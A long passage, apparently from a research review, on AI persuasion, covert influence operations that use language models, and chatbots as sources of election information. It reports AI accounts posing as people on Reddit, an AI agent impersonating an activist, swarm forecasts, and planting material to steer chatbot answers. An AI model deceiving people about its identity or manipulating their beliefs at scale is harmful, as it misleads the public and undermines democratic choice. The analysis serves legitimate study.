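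After the first stage of training, on conspiracy websites, the small model's texts produced an average shift of 0.103 on the study's scale. A second stage, on persuasive arguments, raised this to 0.178, an increase of 73% or 0.30 standard deviations. A third stage, on pairs of more and less persuasive arguments, made no clear difference (0.185). GPT-4's texts produced a shift of 0.055, about the same as the neutral texts' 0.056.

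If these results are correct, a small model with the right training was far more persuasive than a much more capable one without it. The comparison between the first two stages is fairly convincing, because researchers changed only the training, and training in argument is unlikely to have made the model better at maths. The finding also agrees with a British study of 19 models and 76,977 people, in which post-training and prompting affected persuasiveness more than model size did.

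The GPT-4 result is much less certain. In a follow-up analysis in the same paper, GPT-4 clearly outperformed the neutral texts at low, middle and high starting levels of agreement, which is hard to reconcile with the nearly identical averages. Dalmiere and colleagues also hadn't registered their plan in advance, and they tested GPT-4 only through static texts. The study therefore doesn't establish that general capability is no help.

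### How developers and regulators classify the risk

OpenAI used to treat persuasion as one of the abilities that could make a model too dangerous to release. In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, it tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons and autonomous action. OpenAI tested whether text from its models changed opinions as much as human writing did, and later compared models' arguments with replies from a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. It rated GPT-4o a "medium" risk.

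In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the tracked categories. The revised framework reserves these for severe, measurable and new risks whose harm would be sudden or impossible to reverse. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion in other ways, including by banning the use of its products for political campaigning or lobbying and by investigating influence operations.

Those criteria suit a biological weapon much better than a gradual change in public opinion, which can do serious damage without any single sudden event. Usage rules can still be a sensible response, since the harm depends largely on who is using a model and how many people they reach. But even with a ban on campaigning, only regular tests on people can show whether each new model is more persuasive than the last.

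In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. The new threshold covers models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. The company said the addition built on its research into how generative AI manipulates people.

In 2026 Google DeepMind released results from experiments on finance, health and public policy with people in Britain, the United States and India. How often a model used manipulative tactics did not reliably predict how well it changed people's beliefs or behaviour, and results differed between topics and countries. A developer who only counts manipulative phrases in transcripts could therefore misjudge a model's influence.

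Anthropic gave a third reason for its approach in the October 2024 version of its safety policy. It acknowledged that highly persuasive models could be dangerous but thought persuasive ability was too poorly understood to make commitments about.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter requires developers of the most powerful models to always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation, which it defines as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. Manipulation is included because the AI Act counts harm to democratic processes among the systemic risks of these models. OpenAI had stopped tracking this risk under its own framework three months earlier, but agreed to assess it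 by signing the code.

### Whether influence comes with general ability, after it or before it

The small models that became much more persuasive after brief training show that a developer can raise persuasiveness without raising general capability. General capability may still help. Persuading someone with evidence requires knowledge, an understanding of what the other person has said and the reasoning to answer it, so a developer who improves these for other purposes would get a more persuasive model without trying. The most capable persuaders in Cheng and You's tests did best, which fits this explanation.

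Others expect influence to lag behind general ability, because feedback from real people is slow and costly. A computer can check the answer to a maths problem in a fraction of a second, so a model can practise millions of times, but each attempt at persuasion takes up a person's time. If opinions vary by about 20 points from person to person, a standard calculation suggests that detecting a one-point difference between two versions of a model would take roughly 12,600 conversations in total. At 14 minutes each and $20 an hour, paying participants alone would cost about $59,000.

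A large AI company could easily pay that for one comparison, but not for each of the many small adjustments it makes in training. It could instead collect a large set of conversations once and use them to train a reward model, which is why *Risks from AI persuasion* regards feedback as cheap. But whatever its budget, a developer has to wait six months to learn which arguments still have an effect after six months. Simulated audiences respond immediately, but they can't show which effects last. The case for a lag is therefore weak for opinions measured straight after a conversation, where AI already outperforms human experts, and stronger for lasting changes in belief and behaviour.

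A third view is that AI systems become influential early because modest skill is enough at large scale. They don't need the superhuman persuasion that Altman predicted in 2023, since X's feed algorithm shifted some opinions without writing any text. General test scores would then be a poor warning sign, because a model could become influential by gaining users while its abilities stayed the same.

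Getting an audience is difficult, as Chen and colleagues found when they advertised their chatbot. Rival campaigns also have access to modest skill. The argument from scale is most convincing for companies that already have hundreds of millions of users, and much less so for an outsider with a capable model and a network of fake accounts, who has to build an audience from nothing.

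## Covert influence operations that use AI

Language models can write posts for an influence operation's fake accounts in dozens of languages at almost no cost. How much this helps depends on whether the hard part of the operation was writing the posts or finding an audience.

### The stages of an operation

The operators first need accounts, or websites that pass for news outlets. They fill these with content and distribute it by posting, replying to strangers, paying influencers or having their own accounts share it. If that works, people see the content, and some may change their minds.

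Investigators can count an influence operation's output, which includes its accounts, its posts and the operators' own sharing, far more easily than they can measure its effect or its reach, meaning how many real people see it. Most news about influence operations is therefore about output. Renée DiResta, who used to study these campaigns at Stanford, warns in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* that "evidence of effort is not evidence of impact".

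AI makes content much cheaper to produce. It also helps operators run fake accounts, because a model can invent a biography and keep a persona consistent, though the platform can still delete the account. It helps less with distribution, because software can choose which posts to reply to but can't make people follow or trust an account.

As a hypothetical example, if content takes up 40% of an operation's budget and AI makes it free, the same money buys 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.7 times, as much of everything. If content had taken up 90%, the same money would buy ten times as much. Cheap content therefore greatly expands only operations that were spending most of their money on it.

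### Russia's 2016 campaign on Twitter

Before language models, influence operations needed many people to produce content. Russia's Internet Research Agency had a team of about 400 producing almost 1,000 items a week at its height in 2016, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*.

The best evidence about the Internet Research Agency's audience comes from Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*. They matched survey answers from 1,496 American Twitter users with the posts that had appeared in their feeds. They estimate that 32 million Americans could have seen at least one of the agency's posts on Twitter in the eight months before the election.

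Most of those people could have seen very few of the posts. One percent of users accounted for 70% of exposures, and 10% accounted for 98%. In the last month of the campaign, the average feed contained about four posts a day from Russian accounts (the median was zero), compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. Strong Republicans received about nine times as many Russian posts as Democrats or independents did, so the campaign mostly reached people who were already likely to vote for Donald Trump.

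Eady and colleagues surveyed the same people in April 2016 and again just before the election. They found no meaningful link between exposure and changes in people's views on eight policy issues, in how far apart they thought the candidates were, or in how they voted.

This null result has limits too. For all but one of 18 outcomes about issues and polarisation, the researchers could rule out a relationship larger than 0.2 standard deviations, but Gauthier and colleagues found a shift of only 0.12 from X's algorithm. For votes, the estimate was a loss of 0.18 percentage points for Trump, with a 90% interval from a loss of 1.15 to a gain of 0.78, which includes effects as large as his 0.77-point margin in Wisconsin. Exposure also wasn't random, so other differences between users could have hidden an effect.

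The concentration of exposure is a better reason than the vote estimate to doubt that the posts decided the election. This evidence does not cover Facebook, the hacking of Democratic emails, or the damage that discovering the campaign may have done to trust in elections.

### A propaganda site that adopted a language model

DC Weekly, a website that belonged to a Russian influence operation, posed as an American news outlet with invented journalists. Until September 2023, its operators copied articles from outlets such as the Russian state broadcaster RT and changed little except the name of the source. They then began using an OpenAI model to rewrite articles, largely from Fox News and Russian state media, to fit a political slant. Some published articles still contained traces of the operators' instructions to the model, which let researchers date the change.

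In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) compared the site's articles from before and after it began using AI. Afterward, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in the busier part of the earlier period, and they covered a wider range of topics. Wack and colleagues can't rule out that something else changed at the same time, such as the number of staff. The operators apparently also had the AI model score source articles for importance, presumably to help them choose what to rewrite.

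The researchers tested persuasiveness by showing articles about the war in Ukraine to 880 American adults. Articles from both periods raised agreement with their main claim. The older ones did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods. Since the older articles were copied from other outlets, the model matched professional writers, a respectable result for 2023. Participants read the articles as part of a survey, so the experiment measured the effect per reader but not how many readers the site had.

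The clearest sign of the site's reach came from a few fabricated stories. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of the US Congress, repeated one that falsely accused Ukraine's president of buying luxury yachts. Wack and colleagues think the site's many rewritten news articles served mainly to make such stories look credible. If so, AI mostly made this cover material easier to produce, and the stories spread because people with their own followers shared them.

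### Influence for hire

Some operators now use AI to run accounts as well as to write for them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes a commercial service with more than 100 fake accounts on X and Facebook. Its operator used Claude to decide whether each account should like, share, comment on or ignore a post, based on the persona's politics and the client's aims. The clients' messages supported or undermined European, Iranian, Emirati and Kenyan interests, according to The Hacker News (2025). Anthropic thought the messages looked like the work of state campaigns but could not confirm that any state was involved.

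The fake accounts engaged with tens of thousands of real ones. This figure is not a good measure of reach, because a fake account counts as engaging with a real person even when it only likes a post and gets no response. No post went viral, though the operator seems to have preferred steady contact to virality. Nobody measured whether any opinions changed.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers nine more influence operations that the company disrupted. Anthropic rated eight of them on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one (content confined to a single community on a single platform) to six (the widest public exposure). The table shows six of the eight.

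| Operation | Output | Breakout Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-government campaign in Kenya | Posts in batches of 50 | 1 |
| French advertising agency's fake news sites | At least 8,913 articles on about 70 sites | 2 |
| Malaysian election platform, linked to a Turkish company | About 1,000 fake X accounts | 2 |
| Fake news for rural Bangladesh | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories | 3 |
| Campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood, linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates | About 300 fake accounts | 3 |
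| Russian operation in the Central African Republic | Daily content for a radio station | 4 |

How much these operations published had little to do with how many people they reached. The French agency published in about 20 languages and got hardly any response from real people. The Russian operation spread furthest because it had an FM radio station that the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary company, had set up years earlier. Anthropic found that the widest genuine reach came where state media distributed the content.

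Even an operation rated three can have a small audience. The Bangladeshi videos received that rating because they appeared on several platforms, but Anthropic found no evidence that they reached anyone beyond the accounts that posted them. The scale measures only how far content spreads, not whether anyone believes it.

Anthropic's sample probably makes operations look weaker than they are. The company sees them while their operators are still planning and writing, and it shut several down before they could build an audience. It can't see operators who run a freely downloadable model on their own computers. The sample is still relevant to whether influence depends on general capability, because none of the nine operations used Anthropic's most capable models, and owning a radio station mattered far more than which model wrote the scripts.

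In August 2025, Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson of Vanderbilt University drew attention to documents from the Chinese company GoLaxy. The documents describe a system that monitors social media, builds profiles of individuals and generates posts tailored to them, and they refer to work aimed at Hong Kong and Taiwan. GoLaxy had also gathered information on more than 100 members of the US Congress. The company denied building a bot network.

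The documents are good evidence of what GoLaxy wanted to be able to do, but poor evidence of how many people it reached and no evidence that it changed anyone's mind. Companies in this business have strong reasons to exaggerate. The Malaysian platform, for example, was marketed as "military-grade", and its dashboard showed millions of views that Anthropic couldn't verify.

### The operations of autumn 2026

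Several organisations exposed foreign campaigns before the US midterm elections of November 2026. The largest by output was Doppelgänger, a long-running Russian operation. The security company Alethea found more than 50 fake accounts, more than 150,000 posts on X, and over 1,000 bots that had boosted those posts, according to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections*. LB.ua's *Росія активізувала кампанії дезінформації перед проміжними виборами у США* (2026) reports that many of the accounts posed as Israeli women and that their posts suggested support for Israel was weakening in both American parties. Links in the posts often led to copies of real news sites.

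Alethea's founder, Lisa Kaplan, said that individual posts got few views but that their volume suggested the campaign might have reached an audience. This is a guess based on how much was posted. It is also unclear how much of the material AI wrote.

CNA reports that the research company Graphika found three China-linked groups of accounts on X that got most of their attention from within their own circles. Graphika also found accounts from Spamouflage, a long-running Chinese operation, posing as American voters. One had more than 200,000 followers, but it had presented itself as a blog about Philippine culture, so its followers may have had little interest in American politics. Darren Linvill, who studies propaganda at Clemson University, said there was "no chance" of it swaying any real political conversation (Associated Press, *Graphika finds China-linked Spamouflage accounts posing as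 US voters on X*, 2026). He thinks Spamouflage is better at silencing people, because its accounts often harass members of the Chinese diaspora.

In October, OpenAI reported an Iran-linked campaign that had published about 100 articles under invented names since July 2025. That is roughly seven a month, which one person could write without AI. Most of the articles were about relations between the United States and Iran, and they appeared more often after the two countries went to war in February. The number of articles does not measure how many people read them.

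OpenAI had given more information about reach in June. Its *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. VOA's *X suspends 13,000 accounts linked to China, Russia and Iran* reports that OpenAI found no evidence that their posts drew substantial real engagement. X's suspensions are harder to assess because X published neither its evidence nor a breakdown by country. X could make them much more informative by publishing how many real users saw the suspended accounts' posts.

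Public view counts are a poor measure of reach because operators can fake them. Digi24's *Operațiunea Matrioșka și armata de boți a lui Putin* describes Matryoshka, a Russian campaign that used AI-made videos of celebrities. Its posts often gained tens or hundreds of thousands of views within an hour and then abruptly stopped gaining them, whereas views from real audiences tend to tail off gradually. One video had 35,000 views, although the account that posted it had 35 followers and had previously posted only in Japanese. Some of the campaign's views may have come from bots watching videos posted by other bots.

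Inauthentic posts can be numerous and still get few views. The monitoring company Cyabra studied discussion of six election races in five states and judged about one post in nine to be inauthentic, according to UA.News' *2026 U.S. Elections* (2026), but real users accounted for 99.8% of views on X. If the share of fake posts on X was also one in nine, a fake post got about a sixtieth as many views as a real one. This is a rough estimate, since Cyabra's count of posts also covered Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. Cyabra also sells tools for detecting fake accounts, so it has a reason to find many of them.

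The best counterexample comes from another Russian operation, Storm-1516. In October a new account with few followers posted two fake videos, probably made with the help of AI, attacking a Democratic Senate candidate. Fifteen bots shared the post immediately. About 12 hours later, three accounts with large followings posted one of the videos, according to KPBS's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026). One video reached roughly 857,000 views within 24 hours.

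Some of those views could be fake as well, and nobody has shown that the videos changed any votes. But the order of events suggests that the large accounts were responsible for the video's reach. Linvill says Russian operations increasingly pay influencers, who know their audience and how to talk to it. AI may have made the video cheaper to produce, but the operators still relied on other people's followers to get it seen.

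### The undisclosed experiment on Reddit

Fake accounts have an easier time persuading people who have already agreed to listen, such as users of the Reddit forum r/changemyview. Users there award a "delta" to the writer of a reply that changes their view. OpenAI has compared replies from the forum with its models' arguments.

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly used AI accounts to post more than 1,700 comments on Reddit's r/ChangeMyView forum. Some replies were generic. For others, a language model first guessed the user's age, sex, politics and other traits from their past posts to tailor the argument to them. The accounts also used false identities, including a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter.

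In a draft, the researchers claimed that their accounts had persuaded people at three to six times the human rate. They told the forum's moderators about the experiment only after it ended. The moderators, whose rules ban undisclosed AI comments, made the experiment public in April 2025 and filed a complaint. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action, the university formally warned the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish.

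The claimed rate deserves little weight even apart from the ethics. The draft never went through peer review. The researchers didn't randomly assign humans and AI to answer the same posts, so they compared the AI with whoever happened to reply, and many people on a public forum write only one careless line. A delta is also a public gesture that doesn't measure how far someone's opinion moved or how long the change lasted. And because the accounts used false identities, users may have awarded deltas more for an invented trauma than for an argument. Hackenburg and colleagues' controlled experiments are much better evidence about how AI compares with people.

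The episode shows that AI accounts can take part in a community for months before its members learn about them, although Reddit said its own systems had detected many of the accounts.

### The forecast of AI swarms

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) predict a more capable kind of operation in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, a policy article in *Science*. The 22 authors include Bostrom, whose list of superpowers contained social manipulation. They expect that one operator will be able to direct thousands of AI agents, each with a lasting identity and a memory of earlier conversations. The agents would join different communities, adopt their language and pursue a shared goal without repeating one another's wording. They would also test different messages and keep those that got the best response.

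The danger, on this account, is a false impression that most people hold a view, which *Artificial Influence* also describes. This impression is persuasive because people assume the others made up their minds independently. Repetition also makes claims seem truer, an effect that *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* discusses. Older campaigns pasted the same message many times, which looks suspicious, but a language model can reword it every time. Schroeder and colleagues also warn that swarms could fill the web with text that later shapes what chatbots say.

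Anthropic's 2026 report describes an operation linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group. The operators had a shared AI agent with long-term memory study about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, imitate him and hold live conversations with his contacts, who apparently didn't know he was being imitated. The contacts already trusted the activist, so the operators didn't need to build an audience.

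People still did much of the managing in that operation, including approving content by committee. In the spring of 2026, tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found that it needed substantial human direction for most steps of an influence campaign and couldn't yet manage networks of personas effectively by itself, according to hugobowne's summary in *Agentic Influence Campaigns*. The version with full safety training refused from the start. Models have improved since then, so the need for human direction may not last.

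The more serious objection is that better agents still need an audience. In Doppelgänger, more than 1,000 bots couldn't get individual posts many views. Agents that write more naturally might do better, but they would still compete for attention with real people, news outlets and rival swarms. Agents can partly solve this problem by replying to popular accounts, which already have an audience. Cyabra found that bots wrote a quarter of the replies to the two candidates' posts in Georgia's race for governor. That share doesn't measure whether readers scroll down far enough to see the replies or take them for public opinion.

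We may also hear mainly about the failures, because nobody exposes an operation that imitates ordinary people well. Good imitation can hide who is behind a message, but it is less able to hide the message's reach, since a story that millions of people see is visible even when its source isn't. A swarm that shifted opinion through many small private conversations would not be visible in this way. But it would need an enormous number of people willing to chat with strangers about politics, and Chen and colleagues could hardly find any through paid advertisements.

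The forecast is most convincing for small communities. Fifty fake accounts could look like a majority in a town's Facebook group or among exiles, though they would be lost in a national election. DFRLab's *China-linked Spamouflage targets Tibetan parliament-in-exile elections* (2026) reports that Spamouflage has already targeted the Tibetan government-in-exile's elections, and that Graphika found it used AI to do so. Operators might need to reach only a few thousand people there, and harassing a few of them until they leave the conversation could matter more than persuading the rest.

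## Chatbots as a source of political information

Operators of fake accounts struggle to find an audience, but people come to chatbots with questions. A chatbot selects the facts and sources each person sees, even if the company behind it does not want to persuade anyone. It usually presents them as a single answer instead of a page of competing links.

### How many people ask chatbots about politics

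*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults from February 2026. About half used chatbots, including a quarter who used them daily. About four in ten adults used them to search for information, and 13% for news. AI summaries at the top of search results had a larger audience, at 60%. In another Pew poll, reported in Mediaite's *New Poll Suggests Americans Are Shunning AI as a Breaking News Source*, only 1% turned to chatbots first for breaking news.

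Estimates of how many people use chatbots for election information depend heavily on the wording of the question. In a May 2026 poll described in caucusai's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, 15% of registered voters planned to get political information from chatbots. In a later survey, two in five Americans said they had already used AI tools to look for election information, according to AFP's *Spewing US election falsehoods, AI chatbots face scrutiny*. *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that 13% of eligible British voters used chatbots this way in the week before the 2024 general election. Fewer people ask chatbots outright for voting advice. Erikson's *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let’s Regulate Accordingly* (2026) reports that nearly 5% of British voters had done so before the May 2026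 local elections.

Records of real conversations suggest that politics is a small part of what people ask. Evertune's *What AI models are saying to voters ahead of the midterms* reports roughly 650,000 prompts a week about Republicans or Democrats in August 2026. If that covers all American users, as NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* implies, it is about one prompt a week for every 200 users. This is only a rough guide, because the count probably misses many questions about ballot measures and local candidates, and because Evertune sells marketing services based on chatbots' answers.

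### Wrong answers about voting

A wrong answer about how to vote can keep someone from voting. In October 2026, researchers working for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG) put voters' questions to seven chatbots and AI search tools. Of the answers about voting logistics, 13.9% were outdated or inaccurate, according to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. Errors in 5.9% of these answers could have led a voter to miss a deadline, skip a required step or turn up on the wrong day. Claude gave wrong or outdated information a third of the time, Microsoft's Copilot a quarter and ChatGPT a tenth. When asked about voting in a Michigan district, Claude gave registration deadlines that were later than the real ones.

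Anthropic objected that some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active because IFPG had run some of its tests through an API, a connection that lets software query a model directly. IFPG replied that it had compared Claude's answers through the API with those on the website and found similar results. Meta and Google had raised a similar objection to an audit in 2024, according to Inc.'s *AI Chatbots Like GPT-4 Share Harmful Misinformation, Study Says*.

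The objection is reasonable in principle, because companies sometimes add protections only to the consumer product. For example, OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) announced on 20 October that ChatGPT now included voting information compiled with state and local election officials. A test through the API would probably miss this addition. IFPG's comparison is a fair answer in Claude's case, but outsiders can't easily judge it because it was an internal study.

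Other auditors report error rates from zero to almost 40%, partly because they count different things. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) tested six models on questions about voting in ten American states. They judged 29% of answers to ordinary questions in English to be flawed. More than half of these had the right core answer but left out something a voter would need. The rest, 12% of all answers, were outdated or wrong, which is close to IFPG's figure. They asked each question only once. They also chose states with disputed or recently changed rules, so the typical voter may get better answers.

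AFP reports that Forum AI, a start-up that evaluates models, found at least one factual error in almost 40% of answers. This measure counts a mistake about a candidate's old job the same as a wrong deadline. By contrast, States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* reports no verifiable factual errors from ChatGPT or Google's AI in early 2026, down from 8.2% and 6.9% a few months earlier.

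Errors about deadlines don't obviously favour a party, but they may affect some voters more than others. In caucusai's poll, young voters and voters of colour were the most likely to plan on asking chatbots. De la Fuente and colleagues found that 18% of answers in Spanish were outdated or wrong, compared with 12% in English.

Omissions can affect opinions more than a wrong date does, and they are harder to count. In Marketplace's *Voters weigh doing their election homework with AI* (2026), a reporter asked Claude about a California ballot measure on campaign finance. Claude gave plenty of useful information but summed up the measure as giving candidates more funding choices. The reporter, who had covered the subject for years, thought the measure was really about the influence of big money. A fact-checker might find nothing wrong with Claude's summary, but a voter who read only it could easily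 vote differently from one who had heard the reporter's view.

### Planted material

An outsider can try to change a chatbot's answers by publishing material. The material may end up in the text the model learns from, or the chatbot may find it when searching the web to answer a question.

In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, accused a Moscow-based network called Pravda of flooding AI chatbots with disinformation. The network had published more than 3.6 million articles in the previous year. NewsGuard said that ten major chatbots repeated the network's arguments a third of the time, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025).

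Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found much less repetition. They asked four chatbots 13 questions based on Kremlin-linked claims, several times each from Britain and Switzerland, and collected 416 answers. Only 5% supported a false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site. Most of the answers that cited one warned that the claims were unverified or disputed.

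Almost all the citations came in response to narrow questions that closely matched Pravda's own stories, such as ones about biological laboratories in Armenia. Alyukov and colleagues therefore blame data voids (subjects with little reliable information) rather than deliberate planting. They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full list of questions and for counting some answers as repeating a claim when they had flagged it as disinformation.

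The two explanations could both be true. A planted article is most likely to succeed where nothing competes with it, so successful planting could produce the pattern that Alyukov and colleagues found. Their results are better evidence that the damage was small, since few people ask such narrow questions. Even that conclusion depends on 13 questions in English, tested on one day in April 2025.

In April 2026, NewsGuard found that Claude still repeated 15% of the pro-Kremlin claims used in the test, Decode39 reports. One was that Human Rights Watch had counted 450 Ukrainians dying each month while trying to cross a river into Hungary to avoid the draft. Eleven Pravda sites had spread this claim.

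Ordinary search has the same weakness, so it is useful to compare the two. In July 2026 NewsGuard and NPR asked six chatbots 30 questions based on false stories from Russia, China and Iran. According to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time. Ordinary search results left falsehoods unchallenged more often than the chatbots did, even though NPR counted a page of results as a failure only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood. AI summaries at the top of search pages did worse than both. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, but those on Microsoft's Bing failed to debunk most of them.

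Governments can also influence chatbots' answers without targeting chatbots. NPR describes a study in *Nature* in which models gave more positive answers about China's government and leaders when researchers asked in Chinese instead of English. The researchers attribute this to the government's control over Chinese media, and they found the same pattern for other countries with little press freedom. Media control probably affects answers to far more questions than Pravda's articles do, because it shapes a whole language's writing about a government.

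### The Talarico video

News that is only a few hours old is often a data void as well. In October 2026, the Russian operation Storm-1516 released fake videos, one of which falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for a Senate seat in Texas, of sexual misconduct. The next morning, NewsGuard asked AI tools whether anyone had accused him of this. Google's Gemini, Google's AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the claim, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. AI Overview cited sources that didn't mention the accusation.

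Microsoft said that little reliable information had been available at the time, and Google said its systems had quickly updated. After fact-checkers had widely debunked the video, AFP repeated the test, and the tools cited the fact-checkers. The companies' explanation is therefore plausible, but it doesn't excuse citing pages with nothing about the accusation, because a chatbot could have replied that it had found no reliable report.

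The Council on Foreign Relations article argues, without giving evidence, that chatbots helped the claim reach a much broader audience than a social media post could. The video was already spreading widely on X, and nobody has published how many people asked a chatbot about it. Many who asked had probably seen the video and wanted to check it. If so, the chatbots misled some of the more careful viewers, which is a different harm from spreading the story and may be worse per person.

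### When the owner changes the answers

Chatbots usually start each conversation with standing instructions from the company that runs them, called a system prompt. The company can change a chatbot's answers for every user at once by editing these instructions.

On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot built into X by Elon Musk's company xAI, started bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about unrelated subjects such as baseball. xAI said an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt had directed it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised to publish Grok's prompts and monitor its answers around the clock. In February 2025, users had discovered an instruction in Grok's prompt to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI blamed an employee and removed the instruction.

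In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic comments and praised Hitler after xAI had told the chatbot not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. xAI apologised and withdrew the instruction. The same month, users noticed that xAI's new model, Grok 4, sometimes searched for Elon Musk's opinions before answering questions on contested subjects.

Nobody measured whether any of this changed people's opinions, and answers about South Africa in a conversation about baseball probably persuaded hardly anyone. Users noticed the change because it was clumsy. A slight preference for sources that favour one party would be much harder to detect, particularly since companies don't disclose how their chatbots choose sources. David Rand, who has co-written several experimental studies of persuasion by chatbots, warns in Futurism's *Based Voters* that companies could meaningfully change people's minds if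 they "put a thumb on the scale".

### Slant in ordinary help

A chatbot can also shift opinions while helping with another task. Jakesch, Naaman and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to suggest text favouring one side as they typed. Their posts leaned towards that side, and so did their answers in a survey afterwards.

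Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues later found similar shifts on other social issues in two experiments with 2,582 people. Most participants didn't notice that the suggestions were biased, and warning them before or after they wrote didn't reduce the effect. The assistant also influenced people more than similar suggestions shown as static text did, so information alone can't explain the shift. People may partly persuade themselves by writing a view down.

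Fisher, Reinecke and colleagues (2025) had 299 Democrats and Republicans discuss little-known political topics with a chatbot and, in a second task, act as a mayor dividing money between public services. The researchers instructed some of the chatbots to lean left or right. After about five exchanges on average, people who used these chatbots had moved towards the chatbot's side, even when their own party was on the other side.

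The researchers in all these studies created the bias themselves and measured opinions soon after the task, so the results show what a slanted assistant can do, but not how slanted commercial chatbots are or whether the effect lasts. Fisher and colleagues also chose topics on which few people had firm views, and a chatbot would probably have less influence on opinions about a president. But voters often use chatbots for the contests they know least about. Several people interviewed for NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* relied on chatbots for local races with little news coverage, where errors and planted articles are also hardest to catch.

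Some evidence suggests that commercial chatbots are slanted. Before the 2025 Dutch election, the country's data protection authority found that popular chatbots vastly over-recommended two of 15 parties and ignored the middle ground, according to Erikson. The companies probably didn't intend this. NPR posed as voters with different politics and asked five chatbots whom to vote for in the American midterms. All five declined at first, but four listed preferred candidates after two or three prompts, for example when told that the voter was in a hurry.

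Such lists follow the user's stated views, so they don't all push in one direction. Fortune (2025) reports that MIT researchers analysed 16 million answers about the 2024 election and found that statements such as "I am a Democrat" changed the models' responses to varying degrees. Rafael Batista, who studies AI at Johns Hopkins University, worries that people will "leave more confident, without necessarily learning more about the world", which a measure of average opinion would not detect.

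### Campaigning for the chatbot's answer

Political campaigns have started trying to influence what chatbots say about their candidates. The practice is called generative engine optimisation, after search engine optimisation, which aims to get websites to the top of search results. A campaign asks chatbots the questions voters are likely to ask, checks which sources the answers cite, and then publishes or corrects material there.

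On the left, the advocacy group Run for Something launched CampSight, a platform that tracks AI models' answers about candidates and issues and recommends ways to change them. On the right, the Center for Campaign Innovation has published research on the sources that models cite most. The Standard quoted the center's director, Eric Wilson, as saying, "We're campaigning for the AI vote now." NOTUS describes similar research for Democrats that used Senator Jon Ossoff's campaign as its example.

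Much of this is harmless or even useful, since candidates who publish clear positions make it easier for chatbots to answer accurately. But the method is close to what NewsGuard accused the Pravda network of doing, and it favours whoever puts in the most effort. IFPG found that chatbots cited less trustworthy sources when questions were based on opponents' attacks on a candidate, so answers about attacks may be the easiest to influence with planted material. The firms selling these services have a reason to exaggerate their effectiveness, and there is no good evidence yet that optimised answers have won anyone votes.

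### Chatbots that correct false beliefs

The same ability to supply facts on any subject can make people better informed. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and discuss it with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. Three rounds of conversation reduced belief in the theory by about 20% on average, and the effect hadn't faded two months later. A professional fact-checker rated more than 99% of a sample of the model's claims as true. In later experiments, the effect remained when participants thought they were talking to a human expert, but disappeared when the researchers stopped the model from using facts and evidence.

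Costello and colleagues had instructed the model to argue against the theory, so their experiment differs somewhat from someone asking a chatbot a neutral question. In experiments released in 2026, some of the same researchers found that GPT-4o could also raise belief in conspiracy theories, about as well as it could lower it. Telling the model to use only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to promote them.

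Current chatbots mostly defend the facts without special instructions. De la Fuente and colleagues put loaded questions about election fraud and similar claims to six models, and none endorsed the false claim more than 4% of the time. According to AFP, the Brennan Center, a policy institute, found that leading chatbots kept rejecting election conspiracy theories even under repeated challenges from researchers. But the same chatbots made at least one factual error in 32.5% of answers, according to MundoNow's *Voters Turn to AI Ahead of 2026 Elections* (2026). A chatbot can reliably reject a famous falsehood and still get a local election deadline wrong, because the falsehood has hundreds of published rebuttals, while the deadline may be on one county website.

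In experiments with ordinary questions, the AI Security Institute found that people who used a chatbot to research political issues learned about as much as people who searched the web. Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) gave American voters AI-written warnings about election rumours shortly before the 2024 election. The warnings reduced belief in the rumours, and a static article worked about as well as a chatbot, so conversation may not be essential.

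### Influence without argument

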